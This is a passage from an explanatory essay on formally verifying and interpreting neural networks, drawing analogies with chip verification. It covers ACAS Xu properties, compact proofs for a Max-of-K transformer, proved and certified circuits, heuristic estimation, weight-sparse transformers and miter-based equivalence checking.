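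The ACAS Xu properties are broader than local robustness, because each covers a whole region of situations that engineers described in advance. A global property applies to every input. Property 7 is global for the one network on which Katz and colleagues checked it. It requires that network never to advise a strong turn, whatever the inputs. The other nine properties each cover only part of the input space. Some global properties compare two inputs, such as a requirement that any two similar inputs produce similar outputs. The competition's file format could not express these properties directly until its 2026 version, because they involve running the same network twice.

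### From one decision to a whole flight

Even a global proof about the networks would not show that the aircraft avoid each other, because a network makes only one decision at a time. After each decision the aircraft turns, the distances and angles change, and the next decision may come from a different one of the 45 networks. Closed-loop analysis covers this cycle. Zhou and Tripakis, in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, define the goal as showing that every state the system can reach is safe, however long it runs. They use invariants, as Intel did for the Core i7. For aircraft, an invariant would be a set of situations that includes all the starting ones, contains no collisions, and that the system can never leave.

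Verifiers can do this for very small systems. One VNN-COMP benchmark combines a controller, a model of the machine it controls and a proposed invariant into a single network with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The verifier must determine whether the invariant holds throughout the allowed range of states. Three tools settled all 12 problems in 2026, proving the invariant in six and finding counterexamples in the other six.

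For larger systems, researchers try to divide the proof between the network and the rest of the system. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) starts from the safety property of the whole system and works out what the network must do to ensure it. A neural network verifier then checks that the network does this, and a theorem prover checks the rest of the argument. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposed a similar division and identified finding suitable assumptions as the main challenge.

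Nobody had derived the ten ACAS Xu properties in this way. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the closed loop under assumptions that make the networks' task easier: perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory instantly, and an intruder that flies in a straight line. They still found encounters that end in a collision.

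## Max-of-K: proving a small transformer's accuracy from its reverse-engineered parts

Intel's proofs relied on documented parts and interfaces, but trained networks such as those for ACAS Xu have none. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to write that kind of documentation after training, by working out what a network's parts are and what each one does.

### A microprocessor studied like a brain

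Methods for this work are hard to evaluate because nobody knows the right answer for a brain or a large network. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried standard neuroscience methods on a system that engineers fully understand, the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that powered the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. The resulting simulation could run video games, and Jonas and Kording could record or change anything in it. They studied the simulated chip as it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

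In one experiment they removed each transistor in turn and checked whether three games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games from starting. The other 385 mattered for only one or two games. These belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, which one game happened to need during start-up and another didn't, so a neuroscientist who concluded that some of them were "Donkey Kong transistors" would be mistaken.

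Other methods were misleading too. Some transistors switched at a rate that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel, although they had no direct role in setting it. A statistical method for tracing influence correctly found that the instruction decoder affects the status bits, but for Pitfall it missed how the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, affects the other registers. Jonas and Kording did find the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. But their findings fell far short of the description engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and sends numbers from its registers to an arithmetic unit.

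Neuroscientists disagreed about how much this proves. According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, some people who heard Jonas present the work called it an attack on a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute found the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He pointed out that brains are partly random, have many backup circuits and rewire themselves as they learn, and that a processor's software is separate from its hardware. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory was more sympathetic and agreed that current methods might never explain how the brain computes.

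A trained network resembles both the simulated chip and a brain. As with the chip, researchers can run any experiment on it, and its connections don't change while it runs. But as in a brain, the connections are the program, and nobody designed them. So the failure on the chip doesn't prove that similar methods must fail on networks, though it shows that complete data isn't enough. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that Jonas and Kording lacked a theory of which structures do which jobs, and that much research on AI systems now repeats the mistake. Jonas and Kording thought the right structure would be fairly easy to test if somebody could guess it. For example, someone who knows how binary addition works might be able to look for an adder.

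### How a small transformer finds the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out such a structure for a very small transformer and turned it into a proof. They trained 151 networks, each from a different random start, to output the largest of K numbers, a task called Max-of-K. In the main experiments, K was 4 and the inputs were whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has about 8,300 weights. On average, the networks get 99.92% of all possible inputs right.

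A transformer treats its input as a sequence of positions, and its attention heads move information between them. These networks have just one head. It gives each of the four numbers a score and converts the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. The network then calculates a total for each of the 64 possible answers and outputs the answer with the highest total. Leaving out some small terms that depend on position, the total for answer a is

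total(a) = w₁C(t₁, a) + w₂C(t₂, a) + w₃C(t₃, a) + w₄C(t₄, a) + D(t₄, a)

Here t₁ to t₄ are the input numbers and w₁ to w₄ are their shares of attention. C is a 64-by-64 table that gives the effect of attending to each number. D is a table of the same size that gives the last number's direct effect, without going through the head. Multiplying the network's weight matrices together gives both tables.

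The tables show that the network attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. The attention score rises steadily with the size of the number, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. In nearly every row of C, the highest value is for the number itself, so attending to a number raises that number's total most. The values in D are small.

Suppose the input is 20, 12, 19, 7. The 20 gets about 77.5% of the attention, the 19 gets 22.5%, and the other two get almost none. In a typical row of C, the value for the number itself is about 21.7 higher than the others. That puts 20 ahead of 19 by about

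0.775 × 21.7 − 0.225 × 21.7 ≈ 11.9

The values in D are typically around 2.5, too small to change the result. Copying is unreliable for numbers of about 6 and below, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens for roughly one input in 7,000.

### Testing the explanation

An explanation can fit everything researchers have observed and still be wrong about how the network works. Causal abstraction is a stricter test, in which researchers make the same change to the explanation and to the network, then check whether both give the same new answer.

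The explanation of Max-of-4 has two steps: find the largest number, then output it. To test it, a researcher could run the network on 20, 12, 19, 7 and save what the attention head passes on, then run it on 50, 3, 8, 41 with the head's output replaced by the saved one. If the head passes on the largest number, the network should now answer 20, even though 20 isn't in the second input. This test is much more informative than removing a transistor and seeing whether a game still starts, because the explanation predicts one particular wrong answer out of 63. The explanation is a causal abstraction of the network if the two agree after every such change, though in practice researchers try only a sample of the changes.

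Gross and colleagues made a simpler change. According to their explanation, the order of the numbers shouldn't matter, so they zeroed the part of the attention score that depends on position. Average accuracy rose from 99.92% to 99.93%.

### From explanation to proof

A proof in this setting guarantees a minimum accuracy for one particular network. It consists of a program that calculates a number from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any network of this design, the number is never higher than the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

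The longest proof is brute force, which runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. It gives the exact accuracy without requiring any explanation of how the network works, but it soon becomes impossible as inputs get longer. Going from four numbers to ten would multiply the number of inputs by 64⁶, or about 69 billion.

The next proof relies on a fact about attention. Take the input 20, 12, 19, 7 again, and compare it with two simpler inputs:

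- 20, 12, 12, 7
- 20, 19, 19, 7

Attention is a weighted average. Before the network divides by the total weight, each number adds its own amount to 20's lead over any given wrong answer. The sum for the original input is therefore halfway between the sums for the two simpler ones. If 20 leads in both, it must also lead in the original. So the program only has to check inputs made up of the largest number, the last number and one other. There are at most 64³ (about 262,000) combinations of these. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof. The program also calculates tables such as C and D once and reuses them, which saves far more computation than checking fewer inputs does.

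The cubic proof guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%. This is lower than the true accuracy because the proof assumes the worst possible order of the numbers and counts an input as wrong if the network fails on any of the simpler inputs. With ten numbers instead of four, the proof would need only about six times as much computation.

To make the proof shorter still, the program has to avoid checking every combination of three numbers, which requires the rest of the explanation. For example, the network pays little attention to numbers well below the largest, so the program can treat them as a group and assume that the most harmful one is present. It can also minimize two quantities separately and add the results, but the total can be much lower than the true minimum. Suppose f is −10 in case A and 0 in case B, while g is 10 in case A and 0 in case B. Their sum is always 0, but their separate minimums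 add up to −10 because they come from different cases. If the researchers know that g depends almost entirely on the case, they can move its average for each case into f before taking the minimums, which then add up to the correct value of 0.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
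| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without moving averages | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

The last column measures how much the explanation leaves open, by counting the values someone would still have to read off the network to know everything it does, if the structure assumed in the proof is right. Brute force leaves one total for each of 64 answers on each of 2²⁴ inputs, while the cubic proof leaves little more than three 64-by-64 tables.

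Gross and colleagues tried 102 kinds of proof and found that shorter proofs generally needed more understanding and gave weaker guarantees. Their explanation treats the attention score as depending only on the size of each number, which is closer to the truth for some of the 151 networks than for others. Where it was closer, proofs of the same length gave better guarantees. The researchers couldn't shorten the part of the proof about table C, apparently because they never worked out how the weights produce the copying.

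The sub-cubic proof would be a poor basis for trust, since it allows for errors on three inputs in ten when the real error rate is less than one in a thousand. It still matters because brute force is impossible for larger networks, and a proof based on understanding may be the only kind anyone can run on them.

### Why small errors add up in a network but not in a chip

Most of the lost accuracy comes from what the explanation leaves out. The attention scores come from multiplying four weight matrices together. Each is close to a very simple matrix, with a small remainder that has no visible pattern. When the network multiplies the real matrices, the remainders mostly cancel out. But someone who avoids the full multiplication has to assume that they combine in the worst way. Gross and colleagues found that this made the possible error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made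 the guarantee worthless. They call this problem compounding structureless errors.

Suppose a value is the sum of 10,000 small errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, the total is usually around 1 in size. In the worst case all the signs agree and the total is 100. A proof that doesn't examine the signs must allow for 100, and if the next layer sums its inputs in the same way, the proof must assume the worst case again, on top of the first. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation, at least for people, of why such errors don't build up in practice.

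Chips avoid this because every logic gate cleans up its signal. On a chip that runs at 1 volt, for example, a gate might accept anything below 0.3 volts as a 0 and anything above 0.7 as a 1. If interference raises a wire from 0 volts to 0.1, the next gate still reads a 0 and sends out a nearly perfect signal, so errors don't build up even across a billion gates. Engineers have to check the voltages and the timing, but once they have, the statement "this gate computes AND" is exactly true. They can combine such statements into one about an adder, and statements about adders into one about a multiplier, without carrying along any error.

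Networks also run on digital chips, so their arithmetic is just as reliable, but people's descriptions of that arithmetic are inexact. "This head copies the largest number" is true of Max-of-4 up to some leftover amount, which the network passes on to the next operation along with everything else. A ReLU removes errors when its input is safely negative but passes them on in full when its input is positive. The Max-of-4 networks do have one step that works like a gate, the final choice of the highest total. In the example above, 20 led by 11.9, so errors smaller than that would not have changed the answer. A deep network may have dozens of layers before such a step. One possible remedy is to train networks to have simpler circuits.

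### Deciding between explanations

Even a proof with a weak guarantee can help researchers compare explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a case where this was badly needed. Two teams had studied networks that learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the 24 ways to rearrange four objects. Given two rearrangements, the network outputs the result of doing one after the other. The two teams' published explanations both looked valid but contradicted each other.

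*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) proposed a new explanation of these networks, then converted both it and earlier explanations into proofs of minimum accuracy. The new explanation gave better guarantees with shorter proofs. It also describes the weights concretely enough that, for the rearrangements of four objects, the researchers could extract the corners of a tetrahedron directly from the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider such proofs a promising way to judge explanations in general. Jaburi helped with the Max-of-4 proofs, so the opinion isn't independent. Still, anyone can recalculate a guarantee, which makes it a better test of an explanation than a researcher's sense of what looks convincing.

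### Circuits with guarantees

In larger networks, researchers usually start by looking for a circuit, a small set of parts that is enough to produce a certain behaviour. They fix the activations of all the other parts at constant values, which they call patching, and check, normally on a sample of inputs, that the output stays about the same.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a neural network verifier to check it for every input in a region. They place the full network and the circuit side by side, feed both the same input, and ask the verifier to prove that the outputs never differ by more than a set amount. Their program starts with the whole network and removes one part at a time, as long as the proof still succeeds. They compared the results with circuits found by sampling:

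| Task | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region | Proved circuits that held | Average time to find a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 100% | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 100% | 17 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 100% | 10 minutes |
| Steering an aircraft on the ground | 9.5% | 100% | 3 minutes |

Sampling took well under a second, but most of the circuits it found stopped matching the network after small changes to the input. The proved circuits were only slightly larger, with about 19 parts instead of 16 for the photographs. The networks were small, like those used in verification competitions, and the method can't scale faster than the verifiers it relies on.

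A circuit that provably matches the network may still not be how the network does the job. Hadad and colleagues give a toy example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The network has six parts, which output

x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and 0

where ⊕ means "1 if the two differ". The network combines all six with ⊕, and the result always equals x₂. The first part alone produces the same result. But so do the second and fourth together, because x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂, and removing either one of that pair breaks it. These two circuits have no part in common, and each matches the network on every input.

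Circuits found by sampling can also depend heavily on the examples that researchers happen to choose. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address this by running the search many times, each time on a random subset of the examples, and keeping only the parts that the search selects almost every time. If each run drops an example with probability p, and a part must appear in more than a share τ of the runs, then the decision to keep it is guaranteed to survive r changes to the examples, where

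r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

For example, with p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5, so adding, removing or replacing up to five examples could not change the decision. Because the method estimates these shares from a limited number of runs, the guarantee holds with high confidence but not certainty.

This method works on larger networks than Hadad and colleagues' does, including the language model GPT-2 Small, because it doesn't need to analyse the network's arithmetic. The resulting circuits had up to 80% fewer parts than ordinary ones and were up to 56% more accurate, including on kinds of images that were not among the examples. But the guarantee covers only the list of parts, and a chip engineer would still ask what inputs each part takes and what outputs it is guaranteed to produce.

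### Estimating the typical case

Because worst-case assumptions make the guarantees too weak to be useful, Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might settle for typical cases. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded their project, is trying to develop this idea. Its researchers want to calculate a network's average behavior from its weights, assuming that unexplained errors are unrelated unless there is reason to think otherwise.

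The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates what this could achieve. Suppose a network causes a disaster only if three conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a disaster is one in 10¹⁸. Measuring that chance directly would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs, but three million are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately. A proof that uses only those probabilities can't establish a bound below one in a million, because it must allow for the possibility that the conditions always occur together. If they do, the proof's bound is right and the estimate that assumes independence is too low by a factor of a trillion, so a reliable estimate has to account for the important connections between the conditions.

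For this reason, an estimate of a trained network's performance should start low. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) suggests that without any explanation, an estimator should treat the network as if its weights were random and predict poor performance. Each valid explanation of the network's structure should then improve the prediction. People wouldn't have to understand these explanations. The Alignment Research Center expects them to be in a formal language, and possibly as long and as hard to read as the network itself.

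So far the method works for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) tried to calculate the average output of simple layered networks with random weights over random inputs. The usual way is to run many inputs and average the outputs, which is slow because halving the error takes four times as many inputs.

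Their program describes the activations in each layer by a few statistics and works out how the next layer changes them, without running the network on any inputs. For example, if the input to a ReLU follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. The program also tracks how pairs of neurons vary together and, if time allows, how far the activations depart from a bell curve. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The advantage was even greater for rare outputs. The program could sometimes estimate a probability a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30%, using about as much arithmetic as testing N inputs, which would almost certainly not produce such an output even once.

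The program often takes longer to run than sampling, because the researchers haven't yet adapted it to run efficiently on real hardware. A more serious limit is that the guarantee concerns the average error over all random choices of weights, so it doesn't rule out a large error for the particular network an engineer has to approve.

Trained networks are harder still. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center, explains that training can make specific, complicated relationships between neurons important, and that the program would need some kind of advice about which ones to track. Nobody yet knows how to produce this advice in general. The center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks, includes one that finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers. It has 432 parameters, about a twentieth as many as the networks that find the largest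 of four numbers. The center's researchers said that just matching sampling on this network would be "a major research breakthrough".

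## Sparse transformers: training a network so that it can be taken apart

Mechanistic interpretability starts with whatever network training has produced. Chip engineers have an advantage because designers accept restrictions that make a chip easier to check. Some researchers now take a similar approach, training neural networks under restrictions that should make them easier to understand.

### What chip designers give up

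A common clock makes all the registers in a block update on the same tick. Signals travel through the gates at different speeds, but their order of arrival doesn't matter as long as they all settle before the next tick. Engineers can therefore check the timing separately and treat the logic as a sequence of steps. However, the slowest path limits the clock speed, and delivering the clock to every register takes a lot of power. The Core i7 stopped idle clocks to save some of that power, which is largely why its proof needed such a long invariant.

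Standard interfaces set rules for how blocks exchange data. In one common scheme, the sender sets a "valid" wire to 1 when it has data, the receiver sets a "ready" wire to 1 when it can accept some, and the transfer happens on any clock tick when both are 1. Engineers can write one set of checks for these rules and reuse it for every block. But an interface tailored to two particular blocks could often use fewer wires or save a tick of delay.

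Scan chains expose a chip's internal state. Kaivola and colleagues point out that engineers can't see or control what is inside a manufactured chip as easily as they can in a simulation. To restore some of this access, designers put a small switch in front of each register. In test mode the switches connect the registers in a long line, and each clock tick moves every value one place along. If a chain has 1,000 registers, engineers can load any state in 1,000 ticks, let the chip run normally for one tick, and read out the result in another 1,000. The switches typically add several percent to the area of the logic and slow its signals slightly. The chains can also let attackers read secret keys, so companies often lock them before selling the chip.

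These restrictions help with proofs, but designers mostly accept them for other reasons. Scan chains find manufacturing defects, for example, and standard interfaces let companies reuse blocks. Kaivola and colleagues write that formal verification often had little influence on design style or decisions. The RTL they received relied so heavily on expected operating conditions that they called it "almost wrong".

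Anyone who runs a neural network can read and overwrite every activation, so it doesn't need a scan chain. But it has no limit on which parts can affect which others.

### Training with most weights at zero

A neuron in an ordinary (dense) network may have thousands of connections. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers in which nearly all weights are exactly zero, which is equivalent to removing those connections (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025).

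The models resemble GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and learned to predict Python code. After each training step, the program keeps the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero. If a matrix holds 0.9, −0.4, 0.05 and 0.02 and the limit is two weights, the program keeps 0.9 and −0.4. If a later step moves a zeroed weight further from zero than a kept one, it replaces that weight, so training can still change which connections exist. Training starts with every connection in place, and the program gradually reduces the number of weights it keeps, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is left.

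Researchers suspect that dense networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by using each neuron for several concepts. They call this superposition. A sparse network has too few connections to spread each concept over many neurons, so training is more likely to keep concepts apart.

### One circuit in detail

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it.

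To find the circuit for a task, a program attaches an on/off switch to every node, meaning a neuron or one of the channels that carry numbers between parts of the network. Switching a node off freezes it at its average activation over the training text, which researchers call mean ablation. The program then looks for the switch settings that minimise

task loss + k × (number of nodes left on)

The task loss falls as the model assigns more probability to the right answer, and k is the penalty for each node kept. Gao and colleagues usually aimed for a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86%. They also did the reverse test, freezing only the circuit's nodes and leaving the rest of the model running, and performance collapsed.

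The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Early in the network, one neuron is positive for either kind of opening mark, and a second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Much later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value makes the matching closing mark more likely. The two neurons and the head's channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 in the circuit.

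A circuit for closing lists gave stronger evidence of understanding, because it could be used to predict the model's mistakes. The task is to end a list with one closing bracket or two, depending on whether it is inside another list. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and another responds if the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. If each opening bracket counts as 1, two brackets in 10 pieces of text average 0.2, but two in 40 average only 0.05, which is less than one bracket in 10. The model should therefore treat a long nested list as a flat one. Gao and colleagues tested such lists and found that the full model did tend to leave out a bracket, as did dense models of similar ability.

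On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with similar overall performance.

### What sparsity costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. The main reason is that graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. On NVIDIA's H100, the units that do this reach about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip reaches about 60 trillion. When the nonzero weights are scattered, the fast units spend most of their time multiplying by zero. Gao and colleagues argue that even a chip made for sparse models couldn't fully match a chip made for dense ones, because it would need extra wiring to bring each weight to the right place.

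At a fixed total size, a model with fewer nonzero weights has simpler circuits but is worse at predicting code. Making the model larger while holding the number of nonzero weights constant improves both simplicity and prediction, but the researchers couldn't keep the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still listed this limit and the extra computation as unsolved problems.

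A scan chain costs a chip several percent of its area. No chip company would accept one that made the chip 100 times slower.

### Whether imposed sparsity is designed structure

Gao and colleagues set how many connections each matrix may have, but training determined which ones, and nobody documented what they are for. Similarly, engineers who knew only the limit on a chip's wiring wouldn't know which block was the multiplier.

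The limit lets researchers trace with certainty everything that could directly affect a given neuron, much as Intel's software traced which wires could affect a result, because a missing connection rules out a direct effect without any interpretation. But researchers still have to guess what each part of the network is for and test that guess.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) measured how often such guesses succeed. They removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". To test the rule on new text, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. The rule passed if it applied to no more than half of the text, restoring the weight there undid at least 75% of the damage,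 and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a rule that held up reliably |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15% |
| Another sparse model, trained on children's stories | 9.6% |
| Its dense counterpart | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

Sparsity clearly helps, but about 85% of the remaining weights in OpenAI's model still have no reliable description of this kind. Even a rule that passes describes only when a weight matters, which is less than an engineer knows about a documented wire.

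Even a circuit that looks clear may not be what the model uses. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained new sparse models and mostly confirmed that their circuits are smaller. He then ran the pruning program on a nonsense task in which the next word should be "is" after a sentence opening with a man's name and "when" after one opening with a woman's name. The program found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, although the model had never learned any such rule. With thousands of nodes to choose from, the program can apparently get almost any answer by removing the right set.

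Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun either by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. The full model must mostly have matched the first name, since it was also right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender. Drori ran the pruning program 100 times, and 77 runs met the target. Many of the resulting circuits followed the wrong rule, taking the opposite of the second name's gender.

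Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed but doesn't claim that sparse training is. He also froze nodes at zero instead of at their average, which gave smaller but perhaps less faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that mean ablation is an imperfect test. A reply to Drori's post suggests a stricter test, in which an adversary chooses which discarded nodes to switch back on and the circuit must still work. This is closer to an environment assumption in a chip proof, where a block must work for any input its neighbours are allowed to send.

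### Training for a solver

To prove a property of a network's outputs, a solver needs fewer cases to check, not an explanation of what each neuron is for. As in the ACAS Xu proofs, a ReLU adds a case only if it can be both on and off for the inputs in question. Zhou and colleagues note that each such unstable neuron can double the worst-case search, so stabilising 20 of them would cut that worst case by a factor of about a million.

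A training program can penalise unstable neurons, meaning those whose inputs may fall on either side of zero. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) describes a penalty based on the product of the lower and upper bounds on a neuron's input. If the input lies between −1 and 3, the product is −3 and the penalty is high. Raising both bounds by 2 gives 1 and 5, so the neuron is always on, the product is 5 and the penalty is low. According to the paper, adding this penalty reduced the number of unstable neurons and made verification considerably faster. The penalty can't be too strong, because if every ReLU were stable, the network would reduce to a linear formula for the inputs the bounds cover and lose much of its ability.

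Removing weights also helps solvers. *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks* (Pham, Ren and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that deleting about 20% of a network's weights significantly reduced solving time. The paper's own method searches for a counterexample in a pruned copy of the network, then tries it on the original. This can find faults faster, but finding none in the copy proves nothing about the original.

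### Training for separate modules

Training can also push a network towards separate modules, by assigning neurons to groups and penalising connections between groups. Two neighbouring layers of 1,000 neurons each have a million possible connections. If each layer is divided into ten matching groups, 900,000 of these connections run between groups. Without them, a verifier could treat the pair of layers as ten independent parts with 10,000 weights each. Most tasks need some information to pass between groups, and the connections that survive would act as the interfaces.

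Separate modules don't necessarily have clear purposes. Many large language models are already divided into "experts", only a few of which run for each piece of text. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) notes that the units inside experts still respond to many unrelated things.

Restricting communication between positions in the text has worked at a larger scale. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, put a gate on every attention link between two positions. They then continued training an existing model to close as many gates as possible while keeping its loss below a set level. In OLMo-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, 0.44% of the links stayed open, and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Across the models they studied, circuits for particular tasks needed up to four times fewer attention heads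 and up to 100 times fewer connections. But the weights inside each part of the model are as dense as before, so the method simplifies the communication between positions more than the computation at each one.

### Whether the approach can reach frontier models

Sparse training from scratch probably won't produce a frontier model. Gao and colleagues call this infeasible, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by current standards, already has hundreds of times more weights than their method can handle. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao describes having to train special models as a downside the team accepted to get very clean circuits.

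Forms of sparsity that need less computation have better prospects. Korznikov and colleagues let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's main block be active at a time. Using a short description of each neuron, a language model predicted correctly 87% of the time whether the neuron would be active, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model that predicted text equally well. Reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 required a network only about 2.3 times as wide. However, their model has only five layers, and they trained it on simple children's stories.

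Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a new model. They replace a dense weight matrix W with a product of two sparse ones:

W ≈ AB

One method replaces a weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. Each unit between A and B has few inputs and few outputs. Researchers replaced all 48 main matrices of GPT-2 Small this way and then adjusted the nonzero values. The resulting model had a loss of 3.44, against 3.45 for a model they trained to be sparse from the start, and needed less than 1% as much training text. They also replaced a single matrix in a model with 27 billion parameters. But AB only approximates W, so a proof about the replacement doesn't cover the original unless someone also bounds the difference between them.

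The behaviours that matter most may also have no small circuit. In a comment on Gao's Alignment Forum post about the work (2025), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to circuits for a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large, and concede that some of it may have no simple description. AI systems could do much of the work of interpreting these circuits, but they would need a reliable test of whether a circuit is faithful, and Drori's results suggest that the current test is too easy to pass.

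More narrowly, Gao and colleagues propose training a sparse model alongside a dense one on a single important subject, such as deception. "Bridges" between the two models translate the activations of one into those of the other. In a first test, the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and passed the change across a bridge. The dense model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar test on the ends of lines of code had a weaker effect.

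## Equivalence checking, from logic gates to language model software

Sparse training tries to make a network's parts understandable, but equivalence checking doesn't require this, because it only compares two descriptions of a computation. Chip companies need it because a design keeps changing after engineers check the RTL. A synthesis program turns the RTL into a netlist, other programs rearrange the gates to save area or power, another adds the scan chains, and engineers often fix late problems by editing gates by hand. Any of these steps can introduce a mistake. Rerunning all the old tests on the netlist would be very slow and catch only the mistakes those tests happen to trigger, so engineers instead prove that the final netlist computes the same thing as the RTL.

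### Joining two circuits

Suppose the RTL defines an output as a AND (b OR c), and the synthesis program produces (a AND b) OR (a AND c). To compare them, a tool feeds the same three inputs into both circuits and connects their outputs to an XOR gate, which outputs 1 only if they differ. Engineers call the combined circuit a miter. Biere (2024) traces the miter to work from 1993 and notes that industry has used equivalence checking widely for more than 20 years.

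The tool passes the miter to a SAT solver, which searches for inputs that make the final output 1. The solver might first set a to 0. Both circuits then output 0, the second because both of its AND gates output 0. If a is 1, both circuits reduce to b OR c. The XOR gate outputs 0 in either case, so the solver establishes that the circuits agree on all eight inputs by checking only two cases.

If the synthesis program had wrongly produced (a AND b) OR c, the solver could return a = 0, b = 0, c = 1. The RTL gives 0 for these inputs and the netlist gives 1, so the engineers could work from an example of the mistake.

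The proof doesn't show that either circuit is right. If a designer typed OR where AND was needed, a netlist that matches the design contains the same error.

### Many small proofs

One miter for a whole processor would be far too large for a solver, so tools split the problem at the registers. Synthesis usually turns each register in the RTL into a register in the netlist, which lets a tool pair them up. For each pair, it checks that both circuits calculate the same next value from the same current values. Kuehlmann and colleagues describe how the check of a large design becomes separate checks on its outputs and next-state functions. If the two circuits start in the same state, and every tick takes them to the same next state, they will always agree. Intel used the same reasoning in its proofs about invariants.

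The logic between two sets of registers can still be large, so tools also look for matching points inside it. They first simulate both circuits on random inputs. Two wires that carry the same value in every simulation become a candidate pair, since a single difference would show that they aren't equivalent. As *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization* (2025) explains, the tool then checks the candidate pairs in order from the inputs to the outputs. Whenever it proves a pair equivalent, it merges the two wires, which makes the rest of the miter smaller and easier to check. This is called SAT sweeping when a SAT solver does the proofs, and *Clausal Equivalence Sweeping* (Biere, Fazekas and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the basis of the state of the art.

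For example, a tool might compare two circuits that each add two 32-bit numbers and calculate a carry at every digit. It first proves that the lowest carries match, which involves one bit from each number. The next carry depends on the first one and two more input bits, so its proof has only eight cases. The tool continues up to the top digit. No proof involves more than three bits, although the two numbers have 64 bits in total.

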